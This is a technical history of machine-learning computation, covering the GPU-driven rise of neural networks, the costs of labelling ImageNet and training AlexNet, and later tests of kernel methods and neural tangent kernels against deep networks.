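| Examples available | Time limit | Excess error, flexible method | Excess error, simple method |
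|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 seconds | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 seconds | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 12 days | 1.1% | 1.6% |

The flexible method is more accurate on the small data set. When more data arrive, it can still process only 10,000 examples in 100 seconds, so it stays at 2.0% while the simple method improves and overtakes it. With 12 days of computing, the flexible method can use all the data and is again more accurate. The first row alone therefore does not show that the flexible method is more accurate in general.

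This explains how computing requirements can determine which method wins even when the methods are not equally accurate. A method that needs less computation per example can become the more accurate one because it can process more examples in the time available. Ukhanova (2018), in *The NeurIPS 2018 Test of Time Award*, drew a similar lesson from the history of SGD, which dates from 1951 but became standard only when large data sets made its strengths matter.

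Bottou recalled that in the 2000s data were growing much faster than computing power. For language models, the reverse is now true. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, put the growth of web text at 3% a year, while the computing used to train language models was quadrupling every year. They therefore studied training on only 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) with no limit on computing. This is a small-scale problem in Bottou and Bousquet's sense. With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. The best settings for the largest models included about 30 times the usual weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Averaging three separately trained models of 300 million weights each gave a lower error than they projected for a single model of any size.

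Such comparisons can easily mislead, because the better method may change with the computing budget. An autoregressive language model predicts each token from those before it, while a masked diffusion model predicts randomly hidden tokens from the rest. When each text is used only once, diffusion models need up to 16 times as much computing to reach the same error. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 200 models on repeated passes over 25 to 100 million tokens. The autoregressive models did better when computing was scarce, but the diffusion models overtook them when it was plentiful. On 100 million tokens, the autoregressive models reached their lowest error after 50 passes and the diffusion models reached theirs after 500.

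In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the diffusion models' lead, then eliminated it by strengthening weight decay. At the usual weight decay of 0.1, the diffusion model had a prediction loss of 3.60 and the autoregressive model 3.88, where lower is better. With much stronger weight decay, the losses fell to 3.48 and 3.42. Xu and colleagues considered these comparable because the diffusion figure is only an upper limit. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the diffusion models' advantage to randomly hiding tokens, and reports that autoregressive models can match it with suitable penalties and random noise. Much of the apparent reversal therefore came from training the autoregressive models with a default weight decay that was far too weak for repeated data.

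## 2005 to 2013: graphics processors and large data sets make neural networks affordable

Stochastic gradient descent could train a neural network on as much data as anyone had, but a large network still needed more arithmetic than an ordinary processor could do in a reasonable time. Graphics processors (GPUs), developed for video games, could do that arithmetic tens of times faster and cost a few hundred dollars. Meanwhile, paid online crowd workers made it practical to label millions of images. In 2012 a convolutional network trained on two $500 graphics cards won the main image recognition contest by a wide margin.

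### Why graphics processors suit neural networks

To draw a game, a computer must calculate the colours of millions of pixels many times a second. It can calculate most pixels independently, so hundreds of simple arithmetic units can work on different pixels at once. A graphics processor (GPU) therefore has far more arithmetic units than an ordinary processor, and less circuitry for control and for storing recently used data on the chip. The units sit idle when data reach them too slowly, so a chip's *memory bandwidth*, the rate at which it can read and write its main memory, often limits its speed more than the arithmetic does.

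Matrix multiplication gets around this limit by using each number many times. Suppose a GPU from about 2010 can do roughly a trillion operations per second and has a memory bandwidth of roughly 100 GB per second. It must do at least ten operations for every byte it moves to keep its arithmetic units busy. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, which take up 4 MB. Processing one example takes two million operations (a multiplication and an addition for each weight), or half an operation per byte. The arithmetic takes 2 microseconds, but reading the weights takes 40.

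If the GPU processes 1,000 examples together, it multiplies two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices. This takes two billion operations but moves only 12 MB, provided the chip keeps the parts it is working on in its small, fast memory. The GPU now does 167 operations per byte and finishes in 2 milliseconds, or 2 microseconds per example, 20 times as fast as processing the examples one by one. About 21 examples at a time would be enough to keep the arithmetic units busy, so an engineer can keep most of the benefit of SGD by basing each update on a small batch instead of a single example.

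Other methods reuse numbers less. A decision tree reads a feature and a threshold, compares them, and the result determines what it reads next. Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005), in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, ruled out SVMs, decision trees, boosting and nearest neighbour for GPUs because these methods access memory too often, and judged neural networks particularly well suited. They were too pessimistic about SVMs. Calculating many kernel values at once is largely matrix multiplication, and other researchers had a fast GPU program for training SVMs by 2008.

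### The games market paid for the chips

A manufacturer must spend a great deal on designing a fast chip before selling any. In an invented example, a $500 million design costs $50 per customer if ten million gamers buy the chip, but $500,000 per customer if only a thousand research laboratories do. Steinkraus and colleagues had seen several failed attempts to build special hardware for machine learning. The machines were expensive, unreliable and badly documented, and they became obsolete within a few years. A high-end graphics card cost $200 to $500, and each new generation ran the old programs faster.

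Early graphics cards were hard to program because they could only perform drawing operations. Steinkraus and colleagues had to store the network's weights as pixels and update them by drawing triangles, which took about twenty small drawing programs for a two-layer network. Nvidia, the leading manufacturer, removed this obstacle with CUDA, a platform for general-purpose programs that it announced in 2006.

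CUDA was a risky investment for Nvidia. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, the company intended it for scientific work such as weather simulation and oil exploration, not neural networks. Downloads peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years. Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 1986 backpropagation paper, told a thousand researchers in 2009 to buy Nvidia cards, then asked the company for a free one, and it refused. A mass-market chip happened to suit neural networks, a kind of luck that Sara Hooker later called the hardware lottery. It helped mainly by lowering the price of the arithmetic they needed.

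### Speed-ups from 2004 to 2010

In *GPU implementation of neural networks*, Oh and Jung (2004) used a graphics card to run a small network that finds text in images. The card took 0.53 seconds and an ordinary processor took 11.7 seconds, so the card was about 20 times as fast. Preparing the data in a form the card could read took 88% of the card's time, so the arithmetic was no longer the slow part. They did not use the card for training.

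The first results for training were modest. Steinkraus and colleagues trained a network with 1,000 hidden units 3.3 times as fast on an Nvidia card as with their basic program on an ordinary processor. But a well-written mathematical library made the ordinary processor 2.2 times as fast, which reduced the card's advantage to a factor of about 1.5. With 200 hidden units, the processor using the library was faster than the card. A rival card was faster than the Nvidia card, but it rounded numbers so coarsely that the trained network made about twice as many errors.

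Convolutional networks needed another step, because they apply small filters across an image instead of multiplying large matrices. In *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006) copied the patch of pixels under each filter position into a row of a large matrix, so that one matrix multiplication could apply every filter at every position. Copying overlapping patches uses extra memory but makes the arithmetic much faster. Together with a good library, this change made the networks 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast on an ordinary processor. A GPU raised the speed-up to between 3.1 and 4.1 times, so at this stage the new chip helped less than better programming.

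The gap had widened greatly by 2009. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, trained networks on unlabelled images with Nvidia's GTX 280, a card with 240 cores. For a layer with about 600,000 weights, the card was 13 times as fast as a dual-core processor running an optimised library. For a layer with 45 million weights, it was 73 times as fast, and a pass through a million examples took 29 minutes instead of 35 hours. Part of this increase came from the dual-core processor, which needed about three times as long per weight on the large layer as on the small one. Without that slowdown, the card would have been about 22 times as fast on the large layer.

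Raina and colleagues estimated that using a graphics processor would cut the training time for a network with 100 million weights from several weeks to about a day. The similar networks they found in earlier work had fewer than four million weights. They argued that slow training was holding the field back, and pointed to language tasks where simple models had beaten complex ones because people could train the simple ones on far more text.

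Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, used the same model of card to train ordinary networks on distorted MNIST digits about 40 times as fast as on a standard processor. Their largest network, with 12 million weights, took 114.5 hours to train and would have taken more than six months on the standard processor. It misclassified 35 of the 10,000 test digits, compared with 39 and 40 for the best earlier methods, which were more complicated. A lead of four or five digits could easily be chance, but ordinary networks had never come close to the record before.

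### What it cost to label ImageNet

A large network also needs many labelled examples. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Princeton and later Stanford, set out in 2007 to collect pictures of nearly every kind of object. She took the categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and found candidate pictures with internet search engines. The searches were so unreliable that people had to check every picture. For mammals, on average only 26% of the results showed the right animal.

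In *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, Li (2010) calculated that checking the candidate pictures for ImageNet would take 600 million seconds, or 19 years without a break. This assumed 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidates per category, three people checking each picture and a rate of two pictures per second. Her team had planned to hire students, but in 2008 switched to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. ImageNet had no pictures in July 2008, three million in December and 11 million by April 2010.

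*Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017) reports that 49,000 workers from 167 countries helped build ImageNet. It gives the collection's size as 15 million pictures, compared with about 30,000 in PASCAL VOC, a leading earlier collection. University research funds paid for the work, and Li recalled that her laboratory spent two years "on the knife-edge of our finances" (quoted in Understanding AI).

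The workers' speed gives an estimate of the total bill. *For Web Images, Creating New Technology to Seek and Find* (2012) reports that an average worker could identify about 250 pictures in five minutes, or 3,000 an hour. Workers sorted more than 160 million candidate pictures. If three people checked each one, the job took about 160,000 hours, which would cost $320,000 at an assumed $2 an hour, or $1.6 million for students at an assumed $10 an hour. The estimate is rough because the pay is a guess and easy pictures may have needed fewer checks.

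Li released ImageNet for free, so other researchers did not have to pay for labels. From 2010 she ran an annual contest on a subset with 1,000 categories. SVMs won in 2010 and 2011, and the second winner improved only slightly on the first. More labelled data alone had not made the existing methods much better.

The SVMs also took a lot of computation to train. In a separate test on nine million pictures from 10,000 ImageNet categories, with half the pictures used for training, Li reported that linear SVMs needed one processor-year. SVMs with a more complex kernel needed six, and ran short of memory until the researchers modified the program. Even on a cluster, one set of experiments took weeks. The best accuracy was 6.4%, far above the 0.01% expected from guessing but too low to be of much practical use.

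### AlexNet

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network in the 2012 ImageNet contest. The network, later called AlexNet, had eight layers and 60 million weights, 1,000 times as many as LeNet-5. Krizhevsky trained it on 1.2 million pictures with two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, each with 3 GB of memory and a launch price of $500. Training took five to six days and 90 passes through the pictures.

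The contest counted an answer as correct if the right category was among a program's five best guesses. The Toronto entry, which averaged seven networks, had an error rate of 15.3%, and the runner-up, which used features designed by hand, had 26.2%. A single network trained only on the contest pictures had an error rate of about 18%, so it would still have won by about eight percentage points, far more than chance could explain with 100,000 or more test pictures.

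One training run of AlexNet used up about $5 of the purchase price of its two graphics cards, if the cards lasted three years in constant use. By the same method of estimation as before, labelling the contest pictures had cost about $27,000. AlexNet needs about 1.43 billion operations to process a picture, and training on that picture takes roughly three times as many, because the backward pass requires about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Ninety passes through 1.2 million pictures therefore took about 4.6 × 10¹⁷ operations. The two cards together must have done about a trillion operations per second, a third of their theoretical maximum.

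Understanding AI states that the cards trained the network hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor could have, but the measurements by Raina and Cireşan suggest a smaller factor. If each card was 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor, one processor would have needed about 440 days, or 1.2 processor-years. The SVMs took a similar one to six processor-years, although their test had more pictures and ten times as many categories. AlexNet needed a kind of arithmetic that a games card could do cheaply, but these figures do not clearly show that it needed less arithmetic than its rivals.

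Skilled labour was the expensive part. Few people could program two GPUs to train one network, and within months Google paid $44 million for the company that the three researchers had formed. In 2012, someone with only the $1,000 cards and the free pictures would have needed a great deal of work to repeat the result.

### Google's thousand machines

Also in 2012, Google researchers tried a different way of getting enough computing. They trained a network with over a billion weights on 16,000 processor cores in 1,000 machines, which took a few days. The network learned from unlabeled pictures from YouTube videos, and some of its units came to respond to faces or cats. Educating Silicon's *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, a blog post by a Google employee, attributed the advance to "throwing more computation at the problem".

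Coates, Huval and colleagues repeated part of Google's experiment on three machines with four GTX 680 cards each, and training took a couple of days (*Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, 2013). The Register (2013) put the cost of Google's equipment at about $1 million and that of the GPU system at about $20,000. It describes the GPU system as having 16 machines, but the price fits the three-machine version better, because the larger system's 64 GPUs alone would have cost $32,000 at about $500 each.

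Connecting the machines was harder than getting enough computing power. Coates and colleagues calculated that a neural network with 250 million weights takes up 1 GB, which needs at least eight seconds to cross an ordinary office network. A GPU could calculate the corrections to the weights for one picture in milliseconds, so it would have been idle nearly all the time. The team bought much faster connections, called InfiniBand, and gave each GPU a separate region of the picture, so the GPUs exchanged only the values they needed from one another.

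Coates and colleagues also changed the network to suit the chip. In the original design, units took input from many different small patches of the picture, and the first program reached only 300 billion operations per second on cards capable of more than a trillion. They then grouped the units so that every unit in a group took input from the same patch. The computation for each group became an ordinary matrix multiplication, and the speed rose to between 700 and 900 billion operations per second. The cheap hardware thus influenced the design of the networks people built as well as their size.

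More computing did not always give better results. On a test where guessing would be right 64.7% of the time, the best units in a network with 1.8 billion weights recognised faces with 88.2% accuracy and cats with 73.0%. Coates and colleagues then used all 16 machines to train a network with 11.2 billion weights, whose best units scored 86.5% and 69.4%. AlexNet had about a thirtieth as many weights as the smaller network but was far more influential. It was trained on labelled pictures and, as in any convolutional network, each weight was trained on many parts of a picture.

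### Cheap arithmetic and scarce memory

Alex Smola, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University whose earlier research was largely on kernel methods, attributed the change to computer parts improving at different rates. Disks grew fastest and network connections slowest. People filled the disks, so they had large amounts of data spread over many machines. They could not move it quickly, and they had too little memory to hold much of it at once. GPUs then did arithmetic 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary processors.

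According to Smola, these conditions favoured a method that stores little and computes a lot. A neural network stores only its weights, and long training compensates for its small size. Kernel methods had suited the 1990s, when data sets had thousands of examples, but data sets had since grown so large that the kernel matrix no longer fitted in memory.

The figures for LeNet 5 and AlexNet show how far conditions had changed:

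| | 1998 | 2012 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 60,000 (MNIST) | 1.2 million (ImageNet contest) | 20 times |
| Memory available | 128 MB (Platt's limit for a PC) | 3 GB (one GTX 580) | 24 times |
| Memory for the network's weights | 0.24 MB | 240 MB | 1,000 times |
| Memory for a full kernel matrix | 14.4 GB | 5.8 TB | 400 times |

Cireşan and colleagues estimate that computing power per euro grows by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade, which implies at least 600-fold growth over 14 years. Memory in this comparison grew only 24-fold. The network's weights still fitted easily on one graphics card in 2012, but the kernel matrix had gone from about 110 times too large for memory to about 1,900 times too large.

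Smola's argument seems right about memory, but it does not show that kernel methods were impossible on a GPU, since algorithms such as SMO do not store the kernel matrix. If each picture had 10,000 features, calculating every kernel value once for 1.2 million pictures would take about 2.9 × 10¹⁶ operations, a sixteenth of what AlexNet's training took. At the same speed, two GTX 580 cards could have done it in eight hours. Training would have needed many of the values repeatedly, and people would still have had to design the 10,000 features. The network learned its features from the pictures, which made it more accurate, and cheaper memory would not have removed that advantage.

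### Better techniques or more computing

AlexNet also used techniques that LeNet 5 had lacked, so cheap computing may not be the main reason for its success. Its rectified linear units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Older units used curves that flatten out at both ends, where the corrections from backpropagation become very small. AlexNet also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step so that the network cannot depend too much on any one of them. Researchers had also found better ways to choose the starting weights, including training each layer on its own first.

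Cireşan's digit networks are the best evidence against this objection, because they used almost none of these techniques. They had the older curved units and simple random starting weights, and their layers were not trained separately first. Many researchers believed that backpropagation did not work well in ordinary networks with many layers, because the corrections shrink as they pass backwards. Cireşan and colleagues asked whether such networks "just need more training time", and on this task they did. The networks also depended on the elastic distortions that Simard and colleagues had introduced in 2003, which gave them an almost unlimited supply of new examples. Digits are much easier to classify than photographs, so a network this plain might have failed on ImageNet.

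The Toronto team tested several of AlexNet's techniques separately. On a set of small pictures, a network with rectified linear units reached a given training error six times as fast as one with the older units. If these units sped up AlexNet as much, training it without them would have taken about a month. Balancing the outputs of neighbouring units lowered the contest error by 1.2 percentage points. Doubling the number of filters and using two cards instead of one lowered it by the same amount. Without dropout, the network fitted its training pictures too closely, but the team gave no error rate for that version. The tests changed one thing at a time, so they don't show how well a network without any of the techniques would have done.

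The effects of new techniques are hard to separate from those of faster computing. Rectified linear units helped largely by shortening training, so they reduced computation as much as they improved accuracy. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps and was practical only because each step had become fast.

Faster training may also have made the techniques easier to discover. Cireşan's five networks took 15 days of computing in total and would have taken about 20 months on an ordinary processor, too long for most people to repeatedly change the design and retrain. Dropout fits this explanation well, since it is most useful in networks large enough to memorise their training data, and few people had the computing power to train those before GPUs. Rectified linear units fit it less well, because researchers could have tested them on small networks in the 1990s.

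## 2014 to 2026: kernel methods tested with far more computing

Since 2014, researchers have trained kernel methods on millions of examples, in some cases using a thousand or more hours of GPU time, to test whether these methods lost to neural networks because the kernel matrix grew too large or because they learn less from the same examples. Enough computing should make them competitive again in the first case but not in the second. Kernels matched neural networks that had no built-in knowledge of images. On photographs they fell clearly short of the best convolutional networks, and the amount of computing they need explains only part of the gap.

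### The argument that fixed kernels need too many examples

In *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* (2007), Bengio and LeCun argued that kernel methods have a fundamental weakness on complex tasks such as vision. They described an SVM as a single layer of template matchers. With a kernel such as the Gaussian, the nearest stored examples determine most of the prediction, so the method needs examples close to every kind of case it has to predict.

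Suppose, for illustration, that a chair can appear in 20 positions, at 20 angles, in 20 sizes and under 20 kinds of lighting. That makes 160,000 combinations, and a template matcher needs a stored example near most of them. A method that learns to handle each of these factors separately could work with far fewer examples. Bengio and LeCun thought the difficulty depends more on how often the right answer changes as the input varies than on the number of inputs.

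They judged methods by the computing, examples and human labour each needs. An engineer can often get quick results from an SVM by designing good features for one task, but they expected that doing this for every task would take an overwhelming amount of work. Both had long worked on neural networks, and their case was partly a forecast, because networks with many layers were still hard to train in 2007.

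In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016), the physicists Henry Lin and Max Tegmark, with David Rolnick, later suggested why networks with many layers might suit real data. They pointed out that in physics, things mostly interact with their neighbours, the equations multiply only a few quantities together, and complicated objects form in stages. Deep networks can represent functions with this simple structure using few units. By their calculation, a network with one hidden layer needs about a billion units to multiply 30 numbers together, while a deep network needs about 120. This result concerns network size and does not guarantee that training will find the right weights.

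### Approximating the kernel matrix

Researchers have two main ways of avoiding the full matrix of *n*² kernel values. The Nyström method picks *r* of the *n* examples at random and computes only the kernel values that involve them. If C holds the values between all *n* examples and the chosen ones, and W holds the values among the chosen ones, then

K ≈ C W⁻¹ Cᵀ.

*Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (Adlam, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives the time to solve the approximate problem as proportional to *r*²*n*. For a million examples and *r* = 10,000, that is about 10¹⁴ operations instead of 10¹⁸, and C takes up 40 GB instead of the full matrix's 4 TB.

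Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht proposed the other way, called random features, in 2007. They replaced the kernel with a list of D new features,

φᵢ(x) = √(2/D) cos(ωᵢ·x + bᵢ),

whose products add up to roughly the kernel value:

K(x, z) ≈ φ₁(x)φ₁(z) + … + φ_D(x)φ_D(z).

For the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − z‖²/2σ²), the program draws the numbers in each ωᵢ from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/σ, and each bᵢ is a random angle. The method relies on the identity

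2 cos(A + b) cos(B + b) = cos(A − B) + cos(A + B + 2b).

The last term averages to zero over random angles, and the average of cos(ω·(x − z)) over the random ω is exactly the Gaussian kernel. With D features, the typical error in a kernel value is at most 1/√D, or 0.01 for 10,000 features. Making the error ten times smaller takes 100 times as many features.

Once the program has computed the features, it only has to train a linear model on them, which SGD can do in time proportional to *n*. Lu, May and colleagues (2014), in *How to Scale Up Kernel Methods to Be As Good As Deep Neural Nets*, used random features on speech recordings, with about 7.5 million examples of 360 measurements each. They found that 50,000 features often worked well. The savings at that size are large:

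| | Exact kernel | 50,000 random features |
|---|---|---|
| Values to compute per example | 7.5 million | 50,000 |
| Multiplications per example | 2.7 billion | 18 million |
| Memory to store all the values | 225 TB | 1.5 TB, or very little if the program recomputes them in batches |
| Growth of one pass with *n* | *n*² | *n* |

### Kernels that matched deep networks

Lu and colleagues compared random-feature kernels with deep neural networks on four tasks. One used 6.75 million distorted MNIST digits. Another used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories, such as dogs and ships. The other two used 20 hours of speech in each of two languages. These are the lowest error rates on the test data:

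| Task | Kernel | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.85% | 0.69% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 42.2% | 43.3% |
| Bengali speech | 70.0% | 69.5% |
| Cantonese speech | 65.7% | 66.3% |

Training times were also similar. On one GPU, a kernel model for Bengali took at most five hours to train, and a competitive network took about five hours after 12 hours of preliminary training. The kernel needed much less tuning because it had only two or three settings, whereas people commonly chose the best network from hundreds or thousands of candidates.

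Lu and colleagues left convolutional networks out of the comparison because those networks have built-in knowledge of images and the kernels they tested did not. They acknowledged that convolutional networks were much better on CIFAR-10. The comparison is fair as a test of general-purpose learning, but anyone choosing an image classifier in 2014 would have wanted the convolutional network. The kernel method had a 42% error rate on ten kinds of object, so neither it nor the ordinary networks it matched were of much practical use.

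The kernel's result on CIFAR-10 also used four million random features for 40,000 training images. The resulting feature matrix has 100 times as many values as the exact kernel matrix, which would have taken up only 6.4 GB. Random features save computing only when there are many more examples than features.

### Whether quadratic time is avoidable

*On the Fine-Grained Complexity of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Backurs, Indyk and Schmidt, 2017) proves that no program can train an exact kernel method to high accuracy on every data set in much less than quadratic time, provided that a well-known conjecture, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, is true. The conjecture concerns logical formulas with *n* yes-or-no variables. Trying every setting of the variables takes about 2ⁿ steps, and the conjecture is that no method can replace the 2 with a smaller number for all formulas. Nobody has found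 such a method in 60 years of research.

Their proof connects SVMs to the problem of deciding, given two lists of *n* strings of ones and zeros, whether any string in the first list nearly matches one in the second. If the conjecture is true, solving this problem takes almost quadratic time. Backurs and colleagues chose a Gaussian kernel so narrow that its value is practically zero unless two strings nearly match. They then considered three SVMs, one for each list and one for both lists together. The third SVM's best objective value is almost exactly the sum of the other two if and only if no string in one list nearly matches one in the other. A fast and very accurate SVM program would therefore solve the matching problem faster than the conjecture allows.

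The theorem matters less in practice than it may seem to, because it applies to the worst possible data and to a level of precision that Bottou and Bousquet had shown learning rarely needs. Backurs and colleagues noted that SGD avoids the quadratic limit by accepting a less exact solution.

They also proved a similar limit for neural networks. Computing the corrections for *m* examples in a network with *n* hidden units takes time roughly proportional to *n* × *m*. The engineer chooses *n*, whereas an exact kernel method has one adjustable weight for every training example.

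Approximate methods have since improved. *Even Faster Kernel Matrix Linear Algebra via Density Estimation* (Shah, Silwal and Xu, 2025) gives an algorithm that multiplies a Gaussian kernel matrix for *n* examples by a list of non-negative numbers. Its running time grows as *n*^1.173/ε^2.173, where ε is the permitted relative error. Apart from constant factors, the algorithm takes about 600 times fewer steps than the exact calculation for a million examples and a 10% error, but only about four times fewer for a 1% error. Training a kernel method usually involves lists with both positive and negative numbers, for which Shah and colleagues report almost no useful results, whether fast algorithms or proofs that none exist.

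### Turning a neural network into a kernel

A Gaussian kernel and a convolutional network differ in so many ways that comparing them says little about why one is better. In 2018 Arthur Jacot and colleagues found a way to derive a kernel from any given network design. Let f(w, x) be the output of a network with weights w, and let w₀ be its random starting weights. If training moves the weights only slightly, then

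f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)·(w − w₀),

where ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each weight. The right-hand side is linear in the weights, so the numbers in ∇f(w₀, x) act as fixed features of x. Their products define the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK):

K(x, z) = ∇f(w₀, x)·∇f(w₀, z).

In a very wide network, each weight needs to move only a tiny amount to fit the training data. As the width grows towards infinity, the trained network's predictions approach those of a kernel method using the neural tangent kernel (NTK). A closely related kernel describes an infinitely wide network in which only the last layer learns.

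An ordinary network and its corresponding kernel share the same design, but only the network can change its features during training. Comparing them on the same pictures is therefore close to a controlled experiment on feature learning.

### Neural kernels on CIFAR-10

The first exact convolutional NTK, in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora et al., 2019), was about 6 percentage points less accurate than the corresponding network on CIFAR-10. By the end of that year, *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (Li, Wang et al., 2019) had raised the best kernel accuracy from about 78% to 89%, which equals AlexNet's accuracy and is far above the Gaussian kernel's 57.4%.

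Shankar, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Kernels Without Tangents*, then tested a kernel and a convolutional network of nearly the same ten-layer design:

| Training pictures | Kernel accuracy | Network accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 originals | 88.2% | 91.2% |
| With mirror images | 89.8% | 93.4% |
| With mirror images, random crops and blanked-out patches | too expensive to compute | 96.0% |

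The last row is a clear case of computing time limiting accuracy. A network can train on a newly distorted copy of each picture in every pass with almost no extra computing time. But Shankar and colleagues calculated that using 100 copies of each picture with an exact kernel might make the problem a million times slower to solve. Their largest matrices had already taken about 1,000 GPU-hours.

The kernel also depended more than the network on how the engineer prepared the data. In a five-layer version, replacing a standard procedure for removing correlations between pixels with a simpler one lowered the kernel's accuracy by 8.1 percentage points and the network's by 2.0. Shankar and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was a fundamental limitation or "merely an engineering hurdle".

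Adlam and colleagues tested part of that question by spreading the computation over many machines. They trained kernels on 20 versions of each CIFAR-10 picture, and on up to five million artificial pictures from a program that imitates CIFAR-10. The matrix for five million examples took up about 100 TB of disk space. All these accuracies are for real CIFAR-10 test pictures:

| Design | Kernel, 20 versions of each picture | Kernel, millions of artificial pictures | Network, distorted real pictures |
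|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 64.1% | 69.9% | 69.4% |
| Convolutional | 81.3% | 83.4% | 85.6% |
| Convolutional, averaging neighbouring outputs | 91.2% | 89.1% | 96.0% |

Before this, the best kernel had been 6.2 percentage points behind the best network in the comparison. Using the extra computing to give the kernel 20 versions of each picture cut the gap to 4.8 points, a reduction of a little under a quarter, though some of that may have come from changes to the kernel's design. More versions might have helped further, because a network usually trains on a different distortion in each pass. The kernel matched one ordinary network, a ResNet-18 that also trained on the artificial pictures and scored 89.0%.

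Training choices that move a network away from the kernel approximation also seem to help it. According to *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee et al., 2020), weight decay and large steps both break the match between a network and its kernel. In its tests with distorted pictures, using both raised the accuracy of three network designs by 1.7 to 4.1 points. This fits the view that networks gain by changing their features, though weight decay and large steps can help for other reasons.

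### The bill for a neural kernel

Adlam and colleagues report that computing the kernel matrix for CIFAR-10 takes less than one GPU-minute with a Gaussian kernel and about 300 GPU-hours with the ten-layer convolutional kernel. At an assumed $2.50 per GPU-hour, the convolutional kernel's matrix costs about $750. Since the matrix grows with the square of the number of examples, computing it with 20 versions of each picture would take about 120,000 GPU-hours and cost about $300,000.

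A neural network can reach a higher accuracy for far less money. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) describes a program that trains one to 96% test accuracy in 46.3 seconds on one Nvidia A100, or about three cents of computing at the same price. The network has an advantage in this comparison, because people had spent years making CIFAR-10 training faster and the A100 is newer than the GPUs Shankar and colleagues used, but no plausible correction would close a ten-million-fold gap in cost.

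Larger pictures need far more computing, because this kind of kernel compares every pixel in one picture with every pixel in the other. Adlam and colleagues calculated that ImageNet pictures at the usual resolution would need 2,401 times as much computing per pair as CIFAR-10 pictures. ImageNet's contest set also has 20 times as many pictures. The whole matrix would therefore take nearly 300 million GPU-hours and cost about $700 million, compared with about $5 of hardware for AlexNet's training run.

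Neural kernels looked more useful for scientific data. Adlam and colleagues used them to predict how well mutated virus proteins work, and beat the best published result on three of six tests but fell short on the other three. On a collection of about 350,000 molecules, their kernel scored 0.265, above two plain neural networks (0.202 and 0.227) but below the best method (0.301). These data sets are small enough for an exact kernel, and researchers know less about how to design networks for them than for photographs.

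### How fast errors fall with more data

Because rankings can reverse as examples accumulate, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured how quickly error falls. They trained a convolutional network and its NTK to tell artificial pictures of dogs from pictures of horses, using training sets of many sizes. Error fell roughly as *n*^−β, where β is the scaling exponent:

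| Model | Scaling exponent β | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.307 | 9.6 times |
| NTK of an infinitely wide network | 0.213 | 26 times |
| NTK of the actual network at the start of training | 0.185 | 42 times |

The network kept its advantage when Vyas and colleagues changed its width, step size and optimisation method, and its exponents ranged from 0.262 to 0.333. Very wide networks eventually became less accurate and approached the NTK's performance, as the theory predicts.

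They also extracted a new kernel from the network after training. This kernel improved as the network trained on more pictures, even when they fitted the final predictor to only 500 examples. The network had evidently learned a better measure of similarity between pictures. The study covered two simple image tasks and compared networks only with their own NTKs, so another kernel might scale better. Adlam and colleagues found that more elaborate kernels improved faster with data than simple ones.

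### A function that fixed kernels learn badly

An artificial problem shows why feature learning can save so many examples. Each input is a list of 30 numbers, each randomly +1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of four of them:

f(x) = x₁x₂x₃x₄.

The training program has to find which four inputs matter. The values of any three of them give no information about the answer, so it can't find them one at a time by looking for correlations.

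Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026), in *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, trained a two-layer network and an NTK on this problem. They measured the average squared error, which is 1 for a program that always answers zero. The network's error was about 0.0003 with 5,000 examples and below one millionth with 10,000. The NTK's error was still 1.01 with 10,000 examples. They estimated that the NTK would need on the order of 30⁴, or 810,000, examples.

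No other kernel fixed in advance could do well either. There are 27,405 ways to choose four inputs out of 30, and the resulting functions are uncorrelated. After *n* examples, a kernel method's prediction is a weighted sum of the same *n* functions K(xᵢ, x), whatever the labels are. Such sums can match at most *n* uncorrelated functions exactly. Averaged over all choices of the four inputs, the squared error must therefore be at least 1 − *n*/27,405, which is 0.64 for 10,000 examples. A kernel that used only the right four inputs would learn the function easily, but building it would require knowing which four they were.

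During training, the network can find the four relevant inputs by gradually strengthening their weights in some hidden units. Once the other 26 inputs have little effect, it only has to learn 16 patterns of ones and minus ones, and each pattern appears about 625 times in 10,000 examples.

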